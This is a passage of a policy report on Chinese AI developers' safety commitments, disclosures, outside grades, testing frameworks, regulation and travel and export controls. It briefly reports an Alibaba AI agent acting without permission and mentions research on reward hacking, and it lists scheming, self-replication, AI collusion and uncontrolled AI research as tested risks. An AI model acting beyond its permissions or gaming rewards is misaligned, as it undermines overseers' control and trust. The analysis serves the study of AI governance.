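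OpenAI's account of its biological tests of GPT-5.5 is an example of fuller disclosure. In one test, the model answered questions about problems with 52 expert-written laboratory protocols. OpenAI compared its answers with those of 12 people with PhDs and set the threshold at the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%. Based on this and several other tests, OpenAI treated the model's biological capability as "High", a level that requires extra safeguards under its framework. A biologist could use these details to challenge the questions or the choice of experts, but outsiders have no comparable material on GLM-5, V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max.

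None of this proves that DeepSeek or Alibaba broke the domestic promise, because a company can keep it by red-teaming its own models in private. Zhipu has less of an excuse, because at Seoul it also promised to report publicly on what it was doing.

### CAICT's 43 practices and other disclosures

CAICT collected reports from companies that had signed the domestic commitments, then launched a website with the AIIA, where it published short summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six original commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic and said they gave no detailed insight into what individual companies do.

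The format limits what such a site can reveal. If one summary described signatories as testing their models with red teams before release, it could cover both a company with fifty full-time testers and one that asks two engineers to spend an afternoon on it. A customer or foreign regulator would learn very little about DeepSeek in particular.

Concordia AI made this judgement in the summer of 2025, and CAICT may have added more detail since. Publishing anything still went further than collecting signatures, and the reports companies sent to CAICT may be much more informative than the summaries.

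Alibaba has done somewhat better on its own. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised it for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. They also credited the company with properly handling an incident in which one of its AI agents acted without permission. This kind of disclosure is closer to the international debate about loss of control than anything in the domestic commitments. But readers can't learn from an account of one failure how often a model misbehaves across a planned set of tests.

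Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba also don't publish their system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a deployed model) or detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Anthropic publishes both, but Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral publish neither, so this gap is not specific to Chinese companies.

### Safety teams

The domestic commitments require companies to have a person responsible for AI safety and a specialised team. The institute's reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba slightly higher grades because both have dedicated safety teams. Alibaba divides the work between the team that builds its Qwen models and its general security team. The reviewers also saw some useful arrangements at Zhipu for responding to incidents and reducing the risks of using models internally.

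DeepSeek received no similar credit. It may well have a safety team that it doesn't advertise, since its recent work on reward hacking suggests that some of its engineers spend time on related problems. ByteDance, whose cloud subsidiary signed the domestic commitments, had a new safety department by October 2026.

It is harder to find out how much authority these teams have. The reviewers found no clear governance structure at Zhipu and no channel for employees to report safety concerns. There is no public record of who would make the final decision if a safety engineer there thought a model was too dangerous to release. A company could meet the domestic requirement with a capable team that its product managers routinely overrule.

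### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The institute's summer index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng and Stuart Russell, read the evidence and gave grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. They judged companies against fixed standards and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades into a score, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

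The table shows the three Chinese companies alongside Anthropic, which received the highest overall score, and Mistral, which received the lowest.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | D- | D- | F | C+ | F |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.66 | 0.33 |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
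| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |

The Chinese companies do best on current harms, where much of the evidence comes from how models perform on safety benchmarks. Zhipu and Alibaba each received a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. The Chinese companies do much worse in areas where reviewers mainly need documents from the company, so their models may behave better than their overall grades suggest. But these benchmarks mostly measure harmful answers, honesty and fairness, so a good result is not evidence that a model can't help with a biological weapon.

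Since the previous edition, Zhipu has fallen from a D to a D- and DeepSeek from a D to an F, while Alibaba has stayed at D-. The difference of 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba is meaningless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the three leading American developers and the other companies. Small changes since then shouldn't carry much weight, because the institute has added two indicators and a new reviewer.

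There are also broader reasons for caution. The institute campaigns on extreme AI risk, although outside experts do the grading. It acknowledges that because it relies on public information, it can't easily tell whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does. Responding to the survey is also one of the indicators, which may have helped Zhipu's score, since it responded and Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't.

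### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and its tests of 18 models

China has a detailed framework for managing severe AI risks, but none of the companies wrote it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It describes how developers should identify risks, set thresholds, analyse and evaluate a model, reduce the risks, and assign responsibilities.

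The framework uses red lines and early warning indicators for seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that runs without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

An early warning indicator gives a developer time to act before a model crosses a red line. For instance, the warning might be the ability to solve common problems in a virology laboratory, and the red line the ability to guide an untrained person through making a virus. A model that reached the warning level would need closer study and stronger safeguards. With only a red line, the developer might not discover the problem until its only option was to stop.

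A technical report also applied the framework to 18 leading Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI safety institute, according to AI Frontiers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluations were becoming more similar to British and American ones in both the risks they covered and their methods. Until then, Chinese groups had done little work on strategic deception or on AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction.

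Chinese companies have had a detailed guide to this kind of testing since the summer of 2025, some of it from Chinese institutions, so they can't easily claim that nobody in China knows how to do it. Testing still requires money and computing power, which a small company might prefer to use for its next model.

The laboratory's tests can't replace the companies' own, however, because the laboratory has no known right to examine their models before release. It also has a conflict of interest. As Paul Triolo points out in the report by Graylin and colleagues, it trains its own frontier models and has commercial operations, yet may also evaluate its competitors' models. Alibaba would have good reason to hesitate before giving it an unreleased version of Qwen.

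No company is known to have adopted the framework. The Future of Life Institute lists only the domestic commitments for Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and it would probably have recorded it if any of them had publicly adopted the framework by June 2026. A company could still be using parts of the framework internally, and there is even less evidence about developers the institute doesn't cover.

### Does mandatory testing fill the gap?

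A Chinese company that publishes nothing may still have done a lot of testing, because the law requires it. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, providers must file their algorithms with the authorities and assess the security of their services before launch. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to carry out the assessment. The standard is officially a recommendation, but regulators use it to decide whether a company has met its binding duties. Penalties across China's AI and data laws include suspension of a service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

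Western companies have traditionally had more freedom to regulate themselves, and they have used public documents to show what they are doing. A comparison of public documents therefore favours them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this problem and gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce the bias. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with the government in other ways. (The difference is shrinking, as California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.)

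This is a good defence for many ordinary harms. A developer whose chatbot gives unlawful answers or leaks personal data could lose access to the Chinese market, which is a much stronger incentive than a voluntary pledge. Chinese companies almost certainly do at least some testing of their models.

The defence is much weaker for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control. As of mid-2026, the institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addressed frontier risks or said how to assess them. The rules and guidance that come closest all have important gaps:

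- Shenzhen's 2022 regulation requires companies to assess high-risk AI applications in advance, but it doesn't specify which risks to look for. It also doesn't apply to the models from Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based in Beijing and Zhejiang province.
- A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement as high-risk capabilities. But its more specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks, including malicious code, phishing emails and password cracking.
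- A voluntary national standard on risk management includes weapons-related misuse and loss of control among the sources of risk that companies should recognise. It assesses how well an organisation manages risk in general, so it doesn't amount to a test of a particular model.
- Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework recommends regular tests for loss of control and singles out nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge as a concern. It is guidance, as is version 3.0 from September 2026, and a company faces no formal penalty for ignoring either.

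A company could therefore pass every compulsory test without checking whether its model can help someone make a virus. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the report by Graylin and colleagues, says the 2023 measures focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive content. A filter that blocks questions about weapons might also reduce severe risks, but not after someone has downloaded and altered the model.

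Companies may also test for these dangers voluntarily, and Zhipu's unpublished evaluations of GLM-5 could have included such tests. But if Graylin is right that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, they are less likely to run expensive tests that no rule requires.

Zhipu has not published the framework it promised. Even very thorough private testing, with results filed with a regulator, might keep people safe but would not fulfil that promise.

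### How Western signatories compare

Like Zhipu, Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but hasn't published a framework, and AI Frontiers described compliance as patchy worldwide. But the other five Western companies in the institute's index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have all published frameworks, so the Western record on this promise is clearly better.

Meta's release of its Muse Spark model shows how a framework can work in practice. Meta concluded that, without safeguards, the model reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. It added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and released the model. This is close to the process Zhipu agreed at Seoul to follow. However, Meta's framework doesn't include the specific test scores that would put a model at the "high risk" level, so outsiders have to trust much of Meta's judgement.

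Having a framework also does not guarantee serious safety work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. They gave its framework a D, while Zhipu and Alibaba, which had not published frameworks, each received a D-.

Western companies have a worse record on the promise to stop. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' conclusion that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic, for example, had committed to pausing on its own, but under its revised policy it would only consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing.

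Critics could identify these retreats because the companies had published their earlier policies. Zhipu might have an internal rule for stopping a dangerous release, possibly one stricter than Anthropic's, but outsiders could not tell if the company later weakened it.

The institute found no independent review of the safety evaluations run by any company in the index. It also found no controlled trials measuring whether access to any of their latest flagship models makes people better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI gave outside testers early access to GPT-5.5, but the testers finished only after OpenAI's own staff had already been using the model widely.

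## Why do some companies speak or sign while others stay away?

No single explanation fits all nine developers. Personal conviction seems to explain Zhipu's most surprising signature, and state backing probably explains why so many companies signed the domestic commitments. DeepSeek rarely appears in public, which may be enough to explain its absence from foreign safety forums. The two commercial motives, reputation abroad and fear of regulation, explain less than expected.

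### Five explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Personal conviction and academic ties | Founders who are scientists sign, even when the text brings their company nothing, and their companies do safety work that no rule requires |
| State permission or encouragement | Companies sign what state bodies put in front of them, and avoid foreign texts and trips that officials dislike |
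| Commercial reputation abroad | Companies with many foreign customers sign international texts and advertise the fact |
| Invitations | Companies are missing from closed meetings but turn up wherever anyone can sign |
| Fear of regulation or foreign suspicion | Companies avoid texts with specific limits, and the most exposed companies avoid the most |

Several of these could be true of the same company, and a founder may not know which of them moved him.

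### Conviction and the Tsinghua connection

Zhipu's founder Tang Jie teaches at Tsinghua alongside Andrew Yao, who helped found IDAIS. Tang's close colleagues work on extreme risk, but they also help run the IDAIS meetings. Either conviction or invitations could therefore explain why the same people sign IDAIS statements, and Tang's signature in Venice doesn't show which mattered more.

Zhang Peng's signature on the letter calling for a ban on superintelligence is better evidence of conviction. The signatories included many people outside the IDAIS circle, no Chinese ministry is known to have encouraged the letter, and signing it would matter little to customers choosing a coding model.

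Conviction explains the company's behavior less well. Zhipu has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, although doing so would take little effort and its leaders' signatures suggest they are worried about AI safety. Either Zhang has had other priorities or he is less worried than the texts he signed suggest.

### Permission from the state

State encouragement is a good explanation for the domestic commitments, since CAICT, a ministry think tank, drafted them and most of the nine developers signed. Moonshot and StepFun apparently stayed out without any known penalty, so signing wasn't compulsory. Still, a signature doesn't show whether a company liked the text or didn't want to refuse CAICT.

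Zhipu's promise at Seoul is harder to reconcile with the permission theory, because the government did not join the ministerial statement there. Officials may have quietly approved the promise, but the theory becomes hard to refute if an unseen approval can explain any exception.

The evidence of official control over travel is much firmer. In March 2025, Taipei Times (2025) carried a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese authorities were discouraging AI executives from visiting the United States and its allies unless absolutely necessary. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that a foreign government would detain them as bargaining chips. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met.

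The limits became stricter in 2026. Some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to leave the country, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. In September the government introduced exit bans on national security and technology grounds, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some executives also needed approval, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. These accounts rely heavily on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the approval rules cover.

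A DeepSeek engineer who wanted to attend a safety dialogue in London might therefore have to ask permission first and describe the conversations afterwards. That could make her more reluctant to admit that a model had behaved badly, and could make the foreign scientists more careful too.

But travel limits explain absences from meetings better than missing signatures. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments without appearing on the summit's list of participants, and signing an open letter requires no travel. The earliest case in the *Journal*'s report also dates from 2024, when a start-up founder cancelled a trip to the United States on instructions from Beijing, so the report gives no evidence that such limits kept companies away from Bletchley in 2023.

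Travel limits would also lead to more signatures at meetings in China than abroad, and the IDAIS lists show a slight difference in that direction. But local hosts inviting people they know would produce the same pattern, and four signatures are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

### Who gets an invitation?

The organisers of the Seoul commitments tried to recruit Chinese companies. Singer says they did so in the lead-up to the summit, once they realised how much the commitments needed developers from the second frontier AI power. If the approach came late, it would have favoured a start-up like Zhipu, where a few people can decide quickly, over Alibaba or Tencent, where lawyers and government relations staff would want to read the text first. This is speculation, but it would explain why only one Chinese company signed without assuming that the larger ones objected to anything.

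DeepSeek was absent from the Paris summit. Liang Wenfeng declined an invitation, according to the *Journal*'s report, which gives no reason. He may have been uninterested or too busy in the weeks after R1 made him famous, or officials may have advised him to stay home.

Some Chinese experts complain more broadly about exclusion. Geopolitechs describes the view from the Chinese delegation in Paris that Washington had used the network of safety institutes to standardise model testing within the West and leave China out. That could reasonably explain why Chinese institutes are absent from the network. It doesn't explain why companies stayed away from the Seoul commitments, because the British and South Korean hosts wanted more of them. Nor does exclusion explain why the eight developers are missing from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which has an open application form.

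### Foreign customers and American blacklists

Chinese developers have growing reasons to care about their reputation abroad. Graylin and colleagues report that text models earn little in China and that foreign use now drives the growth of Chinese labs. A company that relies on foreign use for growth might be expected to sign any reputable safety text.

Most Chinese AI companies with a reason to reassure foreigners have not signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba has not, though it sells cloud services abroad. Neither has DeepSeek, which had even more to gain in early 2025, when regulators in several countries were restricting its chatbot over data security. MiniMax did sign, but its founder did not mention the commitments in his WAIC keynote, which is surprising if the company signed to win goodwill. Zhipu fits that explanation better, since its chief executive supplied a quotation for the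 British announcement.

Liang seems to have worried about DeepSeek's image abroad. He was wary of investors linked to the government because he thought the link could hurt adoption of his models, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money*, which cites the *Journal*. (By July 2026 the company was partly state-owned, according to Graylin.) He could pursue foreign trust without signing anything, by publishing his models' weights and keeping his distance from officials.

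Companies may also have noticed that safety promises do little to protect them from US trade restrictions. The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025, about eight months after the company signed safety commitments at Seoul. The list also includes the Beijing Academy of AI.

The other large developers have had their own troubles:

- DeepSeek: An American interagency panel approved it for the Entity List along with more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June 2026.
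- Alibaba: The Pentagon put it on a list of alleged Chinese military companies the same month, according to Frontado (2026), in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*. Alibaba sued, and in late October a federal judge blocked some of the restrictions, Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reported, citing Reuters. On 23 November the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List.
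- Baidu: The Pentagon made a similar accusation against it in June, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

The American accusations against Alibaba concerned military links and the risk that its subsidiary would divert chips. Nothing suggests that officials weighed any company's safety record. A manager at Alibaba could reasonably conclude that hiring a good lawyer would help the company more than signing a safety pledge.

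Blacklisting doesn't stop companies from signing, though. Zhipu joined the Red Lines call after its own listing.

### Fear of regulation and fear of attention

Seventeen companies signed the domestic commitments, even though, in Singer's account, an earlier pledge from the same industry alliance helped lay the foundation for binding rules. Companies that feared regulation would have had more reason to avoid these commitments than any others, so that fear does not seem to explain why some companies stay away. The signatories may have expected regulation anyway and wanted some influence over it.

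Fear of specific limits looks like a more plausible explanation. Most of the nine companies signed only the domestic text, which has no thresholds and no promise to stop. But the stricter text was also the foreign one, so a company avoiding either thresholds or foreign commitments would have made the same choice.

Two other foreign texts might help distinguish between these explanations, because neither contained thresholds. Baidu joined the French coalition on sustainable AI, which suggests that foreign commitments are acceptable if they are mild enough. No Chinese company is known to have signed the equally mild New Delhi commitments, but poor relations between China and India could be enough to explain that.

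Attention also carries risks at home. In July 2026, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending a funding round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). Days earlier, remarks attributed to Liang about AI competition between China and the United States had spread widely online. There is no proof that the posts caused the suspension, but a founder who saw the two events so close together would have good reason to say less.

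### DeepSeek and Zhipu

DeepSeek is also reticent inside China, which suggests that it isn't avoiding foreigners in particular. At a developers' conference in Shanghai in February 2025, it held only private sessions and disclosed neither the schedule nor the guests (Liu, 2025, *Chinese AI Pioneer DeepSeek Opts for Closed-Door Sessions at 2025 GDC*). Later that year, a speaker who appears to have been from DeepSeek warned that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and said that technology companies should act as society's "defender". The news report of that speech, available as a copy on LexisNexis, describes only one earlier public appearance by the company since its breakthrough, at a televised meeting with Xi.

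DeepSeek's general habit of silence explains most of this. It also fits the domestic commitments, which DeepSeek could sign as one of 17 signatories without having anyone speak publicly. State encouragement explains the signature just as well, and may explain why DeepSeek made an exception for this text. Both explanations are compatible with Liang caring about safety.

Zhipu's case does little to show which reason for signing matters, because nearly every explanation predicts that it would sign. It has academic founders, foreign customers and friends among the organisers, and officials consult it.

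### China's controls on its own models

Chinese developers now face restrictions from Beijing as well as Washington. In June and July 2026, the commerce ministry led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). One source said that officials had also discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. If they did so, an engineer at a private safety workshop would have to judge carefully which test results counted as a leak before sharing them.

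A draft rule followed on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies among 40 in total. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. The largest Chinese training runs so far have used about a fifth of that.
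- It has at least two trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 does, but no model from DeepSeek or Zhipu did when the draft came out.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

Under the last test, a developer might need an export licence because its model did very well in a public ranking of AI safety. The drafters probably did not intend this.

The rule wouldn't cover technology that is already public, and the ministry promised simpler procedures such as automatic licences for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk points out that companies therefore have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final. A developer rushing to beat that deadline would have less time for safety tests.

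Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) said it was unsettled which technologies are controlled and which activities exporters must register. This could complicate cooperation with foreign safety institutes. If Britain's institute wanted to test an unreleased Qwen model, Alibaba might hesitate to send it the weights, though it could perhaps let the testers use the model on servers in China.

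But the draft is a poor excuse for not publishing a safety framework, because a company can describe the risks it tests for and the results that would stop a release without handing over weights or source code. The draft also came too late to explain any absences before the summer of 2026.

### Do American chip controls prevent safety testing?

At WAIC 2026, Graylin heard the argument that selling China more chips would make AI safer. The argument depends on how a laboratory divides its computing power between training the next model, serving customers and testing. A laboratory that delays training or customer service falls behind its competitors, so when chips are scarce, it cuts back on testing.

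The shortage is real. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the international leaders, and engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to them. Some safety tests also need considerable computing power. For instance, to find out what a malicious user could do with an open-weight model, testers may have to retrain it to stop it from refusing requests and then let it attempt long tasks many times.

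But companies choose how to use the chips they have. The IDAIS scientists and Zhang Ya-Qin proposed spending targets as shares of a research budget, so a laboratory with half as many chips could still meet them. In September 2026, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, several times the size of Kimi K3, so it evidently expects to find computing power for its priorities.

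Many of the gaps in Chinese companies' safety records have little to do with access to chips. Asking a finished model a few thousand questions about virology takes very little computation compared with training it, and publishing a safety framework or giving employees a way to report concerns takes almost none.

The argument would be more persuasive if a laboratory offered to reserve additional chips for testing, but Graylin doesn't report such an offer. More chips could also help laboratories build more capable models, which would need more testing. The shortage probably limits some tests that need a lot of computing power, but it is a weak explanation for why companies publish so little or stay away from safety forums.

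### Is Beijing worried, or does it want international standing?

Companies also have to guess what the government means when it talks about safety, as Xi did at WAIC when he warned of loss of control. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu describes two possible motives. Chinese officials paid little attention to the safety of the underlying models while the models lagged, and they may be more worried now that the models are approaching the frontier. A country that wants to lead on AI and sell it abroad also has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Singer and colleagues saw a similar mixture of motives behind CnAISDA.

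If Beijing's concern about AI risks is real, developers should prepare for compulsory tests for severe risks and for regulators who might block a release. Executives could then discuss loss of control in public with little political risk, and companies that had already built good tests would have an advantage. If Beijing mostly wants international standing, it needs Chinese companies to be visible and cooperative abroad. Sending a speaker or adding a signature would be enough, and regulators could keep checking mainly for forbidden content.

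Both readings predict more Chinese companies at safety forums, so a rise in attendance wouldn't show which is right. A regulator holding back a model inside China because of a dangerous capability would be much better evidence of real concern, but no such case is public. The idea has some support in legal circles. Participants at a roundtable in May proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use, according to a summary in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court.

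The commerce ministry says the October draft will help to ensure "that AI remains under human control" (Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). But the draft restricts only exports, and a model that might escape its operators would be no safer if they were all in China. The restrictions make more sense as a way to protect Chinese technology and keep it away from foreign attackers. Rebecca Arcesati raised a similar doubt in July, when the controls were still a rumour.

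The travel limits don't fit either reading very well. A government that wanted its companies to learn from foreign safety researchers, or just to impress them, would presumably make it easy for company engineers to attend. Officials seem to care more about keeping technical secrets at home, and a company that shares this priority has a good reason to stay away even if it doesn't object to the safety texts.
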